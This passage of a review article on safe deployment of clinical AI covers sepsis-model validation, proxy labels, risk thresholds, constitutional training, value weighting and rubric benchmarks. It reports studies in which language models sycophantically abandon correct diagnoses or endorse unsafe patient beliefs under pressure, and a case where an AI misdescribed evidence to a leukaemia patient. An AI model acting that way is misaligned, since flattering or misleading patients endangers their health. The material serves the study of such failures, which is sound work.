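# Safety practices for deploying AI in clinical care: oversight, alignment and staged rollout

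## What clinical AI does and how it can harm patients

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, draft or make a decision about a patient's care. In machine learning, developers fit software to past examples, such as the records of earlier patients, instead of writing its rules by hand. Older systems mostly calculate a risk score from vital signs and blood results, or mark a suspicious area on a scan. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read notes, converse and write recommendations. Because one system may serve hundreds of hospitals, a fault in it can harm many patients in the same way before anyone notices.

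### Kinds of clinical AI

Systems differ in what they do and in who has the last word on the patient.

Many clinical AI systems predict risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 minutes, the model gives adults in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. A nurse or physician decides what to do about a high score.

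Other systems analyse images. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The radiologist sees both the scan and the software's finding, and makes the diagnosis. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025.

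LLMs have made it common for software to advise clinicians in words. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Software that advises or warns clinicians but leaves the decision to them is called clinical decision support. The term also covers the sepsis score and the brain-bleed reader.

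Some systems, such as general-purpose chatbots, talk to patients directly. Patients who use these chatbots decide what to do with the answers, often without telling anyone. In the same survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, while 8% said most of their patients disclosed it.

A few systems, such as the AI that renews prescriptions under a Utah state programme, make the final decision on their own for cases within their scope.

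### How widely clinicians use it

Surveys of AI use measure different things. The American Medical Association found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice by early 2026, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Its headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a November survey in which more than half of US physicians said they used AI every day. Doximity ran that survey and offers physicians its own AI tools, so the result deserves some caution. Fewer nurses use AI daily, but they are catching up. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) put their daily use at 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative work.

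In 2026, 75% of 120 US health systems reported at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). A system needs only one application to be counted, and that application may have no role in clinical decisions.

By September 2026, the FDA's list included 1,614 AI devices, none of which used generative AI or an LLM (The Medical Futurist, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices. The LLM tools behind much of the recent growth therefore reach clinicians without FDA authorisation.

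### From patient data to patient

When a hospital uses AI to detect sepsis, harm can arise at every step, from collecting the patient's data to checking on her recovery. Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department feverish and confused. Staff record her vital signs and send blood to the laboratory. The record system passes the results to a sepsis model, which produces a score, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. A clinician reads the alert, examines her, and orders cultures and antibiotics. Some hours later, someone should check that she is improving.

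Harm can start with bad input. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis score during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count has come back, because early scores fluctuate too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis, depending on the health system, met the sepsis criteria within that first hour and before a blood count was available. The hospital had no reliable score for those patients before sepsis set in.

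Even with good data, a clinical AI system can produce a wrong output, such as a high risk score for a patient who is well or a low one for a patient who is deteriorating. It can also predict the wrong quantity. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists a risk algorithm built on cost, which put Black patients at a disadvantage, among the documented failures of clinical AI.

Harms of omission, which occur when nobody advises or does something a patient needs, are harder to see. Software can cause them by leaving out a fact. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online book for academic medical centres, gives the example of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe may drop a drug allergy that the patient mentioned in passing, or record new chest pain as an old complaint. The chapter rates such gaps as more dangerous than garbled words because the note still looks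 complete, so nothing alerts the clinician. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how people read, not on a count of errors.

A clinician can also misread a correct output. A score of 60 on Epic's scale does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A physician who moved from Emory to Michigan might wrongly take a 20 as reassuring, and no test of the model's accuracy could detect that mistake.

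When responding to the AI's output, the clinician may accept a wrong result and treat an infection that the patient does not have, sometimes because of automation bias (the tendency to go along with a machine when other evidence shows that it is wrong). The clinician may also override a correct warning.

Finally, follow-up can fail even after a correct order, because the antibiotic arrives late or nobody checks on the patient again. A high volume of alerts makes this more likely. At the threshold that Wong, Currey and colleagues examined, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within the next 12 hours.

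### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three numbers describe an alarm's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, so it reflects how often a nurse answering an alarm finds a real case.

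Take 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 18 of the 20 sick patients. It also raises 98 false alarms, since 10% of 980 healthy people is a much larger group than 90% of 20 sick ones. The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%, so roughly five alarms in six are false. In general, with $p$ for the share of patients who have the disease,

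$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Move the same system to a ward where 20% of patients have the disease and the value rises to 69%, with no change to the software. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The system in the table is right about 90% of patients, and one that never raised an alarm would be right about 98%.)

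*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The model ran on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients saw its scores. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of 198,494 hospital visits. At a threshold chosen to balance misses against false alarms, the model had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of about 81% and a positive predictive value of 11%. Clinicians would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

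Vendors and researchers usually lead with a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it does not depend on the threshold or on how common the disease is, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how many alarms will be false. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, MetroHealth in Cleveland had a higher AUC than Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower positive predictive value (20% against 26%), largely because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

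### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record systems to hospitals and held 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024. It released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's information sheet.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked that figure on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. External validation tests a model on patients whose data were not used to develop it. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

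The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians working as usual. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases, which is about the largest share that the alerts could have helped beyond ordinary care.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why the two figures differed so much. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it, when a warning is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh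 did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic's figure was correct for what it measured, but hospitals needed to know how well the model warned clinicians before they recognised sepsis themselves.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A later meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies concerned its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

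The reply has some force. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim roughly held this time. The new version beat the old one at every site, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The results may also be inflated, because the alerts were live and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This bias is hard to avoid. The study did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

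A model's measured performance depends on how the disease is defined, even when the model and patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored the second version against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. When they kept only the predictions made before a clinician had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the clinician suspects sepsis, the AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. A hospital has to decide which definition of sepsis to use, and how early it needs the prediction, before it can use a vendor's figure to judge whether the model will help its patients.

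As of August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan result.

### The safeguards

A better model would repair only part of the path from data to patient, so developers, hospitals and regulators rely on a range of safeguards:

- Developers specify the clinical values that a system should follow and train it towards them, so that it does not pursue a stand-in such as cost or the user's approval.
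- Hospitals test a system before it affects anyone, on past cases and then in a silent trial.
- Designers restrict what the system may do and fix the points at which it must hand the case to a clinician.
- A clinician in the loop reviews each output before it affects the patient.
- Explanations give that reviewer grounds for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, provided they report what actually produced it.
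- Staged release gives a system wider use or less supervision only after it has met a pass mark set in advance.
- Trials in live care compare what happens to patients with the AI and without it.
- Monitoring after launch looks for drift, the change in patients, data or software that makes old test results unreliable, and gives someone grounds to update the system or switch it off.
- Regulators decide which systems need approval, and liability law settles who answers for the harm that gets through.

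## Specifying clinical values and training a model to follow them

Alignment with clinical values is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims of good clinical practice rather than a stand-in such as user approval or cost. Every clinical AI system favours some outcomes over others, whether or not anybody chose those preferences. They come from developers' written instructions for its behaviour, what its training rewards, and the level of risk at which it raises an alarm. A developer can get one of these right and another wrong, for instance by promising to put patients' needs first but training the model to use the cost of their care as a measure of need.

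### Training on a stand-in

A risk model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers train it on. When the outcome they care about is hard to measure, they use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with it. Proxy failure occurs when the two diverge and the model predicts the proxy instead of the intended outcome.

In the best-known medical case, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. Removing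 the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was a defensible choice because, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. The algorithm also worked well by some measures of accuracy, so a developer who checked only how well it predicted cost would have found nothing wrong. Epic's first sepsis model had a related fault because it learned from billing codes and the timing of clinicians' interventions.

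A better label helps, but most labels in a health record come from actions people took, such as billing, placing an order or entering a diagnosis code, so they reflect who got care as well as who was ill.

### What an alarm threshold implies

Even a model with the right target and accurate probabilities leaves open when to act. Suppose a patient has probability $p$ of having a disease. Treatment brings a benefit $B$ if she has it and does harm $H$ if she does not, with both measured in the same units against leaving her untreated. The expected gain from treating her is

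$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is positive when $pB > (1-p)H$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit of treating a true case is 19 times the harm of needless treatment, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 9 times the harm, the threshold is 10%. The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who sets an alarm at 5% has accepted up to 19 needless treatments for each patient who needed one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applied this sort of reasoning to physicians' decisions, with one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without testing.

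In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) used the example of a model that estimates a woman's risk of ovarian cancer. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss the cancer and 15% if they find it, so $B$ is 80. Needless surgery causes serious complications in about 5% of women, so $H$ is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/85, or about 6%. At this threshold, the model caught 98% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 39% of the women without cancer. A threshold of 31%, which produced the fewest errors overall, caught 88% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 15% of the women without cancer. A statistician who picks 31% because it minimises errors has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless operation.

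Clinicians disagree about how to weigh unnecessary surgery against missed cancers. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from different countries, asked about the same model, gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the risk of cancer at which they would operate. A clinician with a 40% threshold accepts at most three needless operations for every two that find cancer. Some of the variation may reflect facts such as the length of waiting lists, because a false alarm does more harm where it delays someone else's surgery. But no dataset can settle how many healthy women should have surgery to avoid missing one cancer.

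Public bodies make the same judgement for whole countries. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England and Wales, lowered the threshold for an urgent referral from a 5% risk of cancer to 3%. By the formula, that raised the number of needless referrals NICE would accept per cancer from 19 to about 32. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues report in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (2025) that the change was based on clinical consensus, which balanced earlier diagnosis against an overloaded service and needless anxiety. Robust evidence on its effects is still lacking.

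They also show how an average can hide the trade-off between needless investigations and cancers found. Among women whose level of CA125, a blood marker, is at or above the standard cut-off, 9% have ovarian cancer, but the risk for a woman exactly at the cut-off is about 1%. Investigating women at the cut-off therefore means accepting about 99 needless investigations for each cancer found, compared with about ten across the whole group.

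The formula is harder to apply to a hospital's sepsis alarm. It needs a true probability, and Epic's 0-to-100 score is not one, so staff cannot use the alarm threshold to work out the implied trade-off between the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a correct one. Part of the harm of a false alarm falls on other patients, because their nurse has left to answer it. A correct alarm also has almost no benefit if a physician has already ordered the antibiotics.

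### Written values and constitutional training

The priorities of an LLM that converses with patients appear in whether it reassures, warns or disagrees. No single setting controls these priorities, and developers try to shape them with written principles.

Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, ties those principles to training. It comes after the model has learned from a huge body of text and from examples of helpful answers. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, describe how it works, which in outline is as follows:

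1. People write a constitution, a set of principles for the model's answers.
2. The model in training produces alternative answers to the same question.
3. A judging model compares the answers against the constitution and picks the better one. (In ordinary preference training, human raters do this.)
4. Developers train a reward model to imitate those choices, so that it can score any answer.
5. They adjust the model in training so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

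Williams and colleagues think that existing constitutions are too general for clinical work. Suppose a man with panic attacks asks a chatbot whether he is right to stop taking the train. The chatbot could tell him to do whatever feels comfortable, or gently ask what would happen if he took a short trip. Both replies could seem caring, but a therapist would worry that the first feeds his avoidance. A principle such as "care about the user's wellbeing" gives the judging model little basis for scoring that reply lower. The researchers propose a clinical constitution, written with clinicians' help, that would spell out such cases. For example, it would instruct a model to withhold reassurance that reinforces avoidance and to challenge a distorted belief instead of mirroring it.

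Their other worry, which better wording would not remove, is that models end up judging models. The judging model stands in for the values that people care about, and the reward model stands in for the judge, so each step adds a proxy. If commercial pressure to keep users engaged has already shaped the judge, it may rate soothing answers higher, and the reward model may learn to do the same. The trained behaviour would then move away from the written constitution, even though the text had not changed. A developer could look for this by having clinicians choose between a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's choices.

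### Sycophancy in medical advice

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the typical proxy failure of conversational AI. Training uses raters' preferences as a proxy for the quality of an answer, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them.

Medical advice from an AI can do serious harm. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son got contrary opinions from two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed. Riley still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer. One case cannot show how often this happens, or what he would have decided without the AI.

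Manoranjan and colleagues then measured the behaviour in nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. Each model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted for three turns on a different diagnosis, without adding any symptom or test result. On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it resembled the right one. The rate was 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

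| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a similar but wrong one | Adopted a disease that the researchers had invented | Accuracy lost on exam-style cases, similar wrong diagnosis (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 |

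MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which evidently helped. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models of two popular chatbots, seldom adopted the diagnosis the patient suggested but often abandoned their original one. Luna switched to the similar wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and to a third diagnosis in roughly another 26%.

Some of Luna's changes in diagnosis seem to reflect instability rather than sycophancy, since it abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence even when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question. For most of the other models, the contrast between neutral questions and pushback is clearer. On average, models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when the patient voiced mild doubt without proposing an alternative. The patients were simulated and used more clinical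 language than real patients would, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes.

Advice on what to do next declines more steeply. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted dialogues in which a patient wants approval for something unsafe, such as staying at home with worrying symptoms. The models endorsed the unsafe belief in 5.9% of answers to the opening question, 58.5% once the patient appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% when the patient finally demanded agreement. Explicitly instructing the models to resist such pressure lowered the rate across all turns from about 58% to 44%.

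The rate varies widely around this average, from 21.9% of answers for GPT-5.4-Mini to 67.9% for the small Gemma-3-4B. Larger models tend to resist better, though *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

Joy and Farhan's grading method is also relevant to the concern about models judging models. They used Qwen3-32B to grade every answer, and its grades largely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 conversations. Yet when the same model played the adviser, it endorsed the unsafe belief in 57.8% of its answers. A model can evidently grade unsafe advice well and still produce it under pressure, which is mildly encouraging for constitutional training. But the grading task was narrow, because each case had a definite safe position that a physician had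 checked, whereas a judge with a constitution often has to work out what good care would be.

### Alignment plausibility

Williams and colleagues offer a standard for deciding whether to trust such a system. They began with mental-health chatbots, whose makers profit from engagement even though good therapy often requires friction, but they intend the standard for health care generally.

Alignment plausibility is a demonstration that the way a developer specifies values, trains the model and oversees its use is consistent with safe and beneficial results. The concept is based on biological plausibility. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor reports that its readings look right and also shows how the light signal the device measures tracks blood flow, which gives a reason to expect the readings to remain accurate. Specification, training and oversight each have a counterpart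 in the way society comes to trust a human therapist.

| Level | Counterpart in human practice | Present weakness, according to Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Professional and ethical codes | Constitutions are too general to settle clinical cases |
| Training | Clinical education and practice | Models judge models, and few tools can detect a failure before launch |
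| Oversight | Regular supervision by another clinician | Monitoring looks for acute crises and misses dependency that grows over weeks |

Williams and colleagues present their argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Williams and colleagues argue for trustworthiness because a therapy chatbot can do harm, and a filter that checks single messages will not detect a user's growing dependence. They illustrate the case with a fictional product, TheraGPT, whose developer makes one claim for each level and revises the values or the training whenever oversight detects misalignment. They hold that the three claims together are sufficient for trust.

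A developer could publish an admirable constitution, describe a careful training process and appoint a monitoring committee, and still release a model that agrees with a patient about an invented disease. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence, before and after launch, that the system conforms to its values in practice, so paperwork alone would not meet their definition. But they let the developer choose the metrics, although they allow that regulators may set minimum expectations. In Joy and Farhan's dialogues, the average failure rate was 6% at the first answer and 76% at the fifth, so a developer could report the much lower figure by measuring only the first answer.

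Useful evidence must be able to reveal the developer's failures. For value specification, clinicians who had no part in writing the constitution could read the same transcripts and mark the breaches. If they cannot agree, the constitution is too vague to train on. For training, the developer could publish results from long conversations with insistent patients, before and after the constitutional stage, with human graders checking the judge. For oversight, it could show a log of problems found in use and the changes it made in response. Clinician supervision and benchmarks that score harm would each supply some of this evidence.

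Williams and colleagues concede that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than the physiology used to judge biological plausibility. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because doing so would push developers to build the missing measurement tools. The argument is reasonable if regulators treat a plausible case as grounds for proceeding to trials. Accepting a plausible case in place of trials would be dangerous, since many drugs with a plausible mechanism have failed to help patients.

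### How models weigh contested choices

Sycophancy is clearly a fault, but many clinical decisions have no agreed answer. Medical ethics commonly uses four deliberately unranked principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing resources fairly). Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, point out that Anthropic asks its models to weigh similar values in its constitution. Without a ranking, the weight a model gives each value depends on its training, so the only way to learn it is to observe the model's choices.

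Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. A largely automated process labeled the values that each option promoted or violated, and physicians then reviewed the labels and revised them in 36% of the cases. A regression on the choices estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to each value. The pooled physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Eight of the models fell within the range of individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, fell outside it and gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

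The models' answers also varied far less than the physicians' did. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. The models' written reasoning usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a patient who read it might think the decision was close and not realize that the model would give nearly everyone the same advice.

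The exact weights may not be reliable. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas, the models' ranking by distance from the panel stayed roughly the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the labels. Checking a model against a clinical constitution may therefore be difficult, because clinicians may disagree about which value a decision serves even when they know exactly what the decision was.

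Other tests appear to contradict the result on autonomy. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, tested 11 models on 208 rare-disease dilemmas. All the models favoured justice, mostly as equal shares and seldom as priority for the sickest, and they generally chose autonomy over beneficence. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) likewise found most models stronger on autonomy and justice than on beneficence. The findings can all be true, because a model may prefer autonomy to beneficence and still give autonomy much less weight than American physicians do. The studies also used different models and cases.

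Zhao and colleagues also report that models deferred to whoever held authority. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. This is weaker evidence of deference than it sounds, because they compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case, and questions that reach a hospital committee differ in many ways from those a patient settles alone.

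### Whose values count

If physicians disagree among themselves, "clinical values" cannot mean whatever physicians would do. One position is that the patient should decide wherever possible. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy, and another man could reasonably choose a different figure. Wynants and colleagues would therefore often tell patients their risk and let them set their own thresholds. This works in a consultation, but not for a sepsis alarm, which must be set before the patient arrives, or for referrals, where one person's caution makes everyone else wait longer.

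Williams and colleagues would start a clinical constitution from professional codes, because these are public and people can challenge them. They want people who have lived with the relevant conditions to help write it, and they want it to allow several therapeutic approaches and suit the culture in which the model is used. But professional judgement contains habit as well as ethics. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about proper treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. Some developers have instead asked members of the public to help draft constitutions. This gives people outside medicine a say, but a majority can still outvote the minority whose care is at issue.

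Chandak and colleagues reject any single set of weights. They worry more about one model becoming the default adviser for millions of people, who would lose the variety they now get from second opinions, than about the values of a particular model. A hospital could consult several models with different priorities, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes. It could also try to adjust one model to each patient's values, but current evidence suggests that this works only to a limited extent.

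Cultural differences complicate every option. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue that AI standards reflect the institutional priorities and politics of particular regions. The comparison group in Chandak and colleagues' study came mainly from American academic medical centres, and the dilemmas were in English. A model that matched that group perfectly might still give poor advice in a country where families expect to share in medical decisions.

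Adapting to the patient also brings back the problem of sycophancy, because respecting a patient's values can look much like flattering her. The difference depends on whether the model defers to her on a subject where she has authority. A woman with an ovarian tumour can say how much the risk of needless surgery bothers her, but her wishes have no bearing on whether the tumour is malignant. This distinction is less clear in rare diseases, where Zhao and colleagues note that families who have spent years searching for a diagnosis may know more about the disease than their doctors, so their objections can contain facts as well as preferences. A model that never gave way would score perfectly on a test in which the patient is always wrong, but it would ignore those facts.

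## Testing before any patient is affected

Developers and hospitals can test a clinical AI system in two ways before it affects anyone's care. They can give it stored records or written cases and grade its answers, which takes little enough work to repeat for every new model. They can also run a silent trial, in which the system processes live data but its outputs are hidden from clinicians. A silent trial takes months, but it exposes the system to the delays, gaps and odd file formats in a working hospital's data.

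### Scoring answers against a rubric

The strongest models now score so close to the maximum on several tests of medical knowledge that the results barely distinguish them. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that evaluates medical AI, dropped three such tests for this reason. Developers increasingly grade free-text answers with a rubric instead. Physicians write a rubric for each case, listing what a good answer should contain and avoid.

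OpenAI's HealthBench set the pattern in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion in a rubric carries between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation. If criterion $j$ of conversation $i$ is worth $w_{ij}$ points, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, then

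$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,m_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij},\,0)}$$

The overall score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

Under HealthBench's scoring method, small merits can outweigh a dangerous omission. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and a rubric with invented weights gives 10 points for sending the family to emergency care, 5 for asking how the baby is feeding, 3 for plain language and −6 for a wrong dose of paracetamol. An answer that sends them to hospital in plain language but gets the dose wrong earns 7 of 18 points, or 39%. An answer that asks about feeding in plain language but never mentions the hospital earns 8, or 44%.

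An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples and got a score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, matching OpenAI's own figure. At that level, the grader still misjudges a fair number of individual criteria. *MedPsy* (2026) compared five models under three families of grader and found that a stricter grader lowered the scores but left the models in the same order. Rubric scores are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

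OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later model o3. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* had replaced HealthBench with HealthBench Professional because the older test separated current models too poorly. The 2026 successor has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. It also adjusts scores for length, because long answers tend to meet more criteria. Under the rule given in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), an answer of 2,000 characters loses nothing, and it loses about 2.9 points out of 100 for each further 1,000 characters. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters, so it lost seven points and scored 43.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8. All three models had their reasoning modes off.

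The *InclusionMed* team also ran newer models and broke the results down by the kind of task.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Treatment planning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
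| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten leading models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 48.8 |

All ten leading models were better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, so a fluent answer is weak evidence of sound advice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of 22 overall in the project despite scoring 21.0 for safety and ethics, a weakness that a hospital choosing by rank would have missed. GPT-6 Astra did best here, but its own developer wrote the test. On three benchmarks that require completing tasks, such as placing orders in a simulated record system, GPT-6 Astra averaged 36.1, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.1.

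The five benchmarks in the ranking also cover a narrow part of medicine. None is mainly about helping patients directly. Of the 338 tasks whose country the team could identify, 318 were set in the United States.

An average can also rise while some answers get worse. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601 after one round of training. On the cases that got worse, the score fell by 0.252, and the developers discarded the round. The paper also reports that the original model lost most of its points by leaving out required content, and rarely lost them by saying something that carried a penalty.

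### Counting harmful advice and harmful omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that measures potential harm to patients. They developed 100 cases in ten specialties from a set of 4,356 questions that primary care physicians had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, changing details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case they listed the actions a physician could plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 across the 100 cases.

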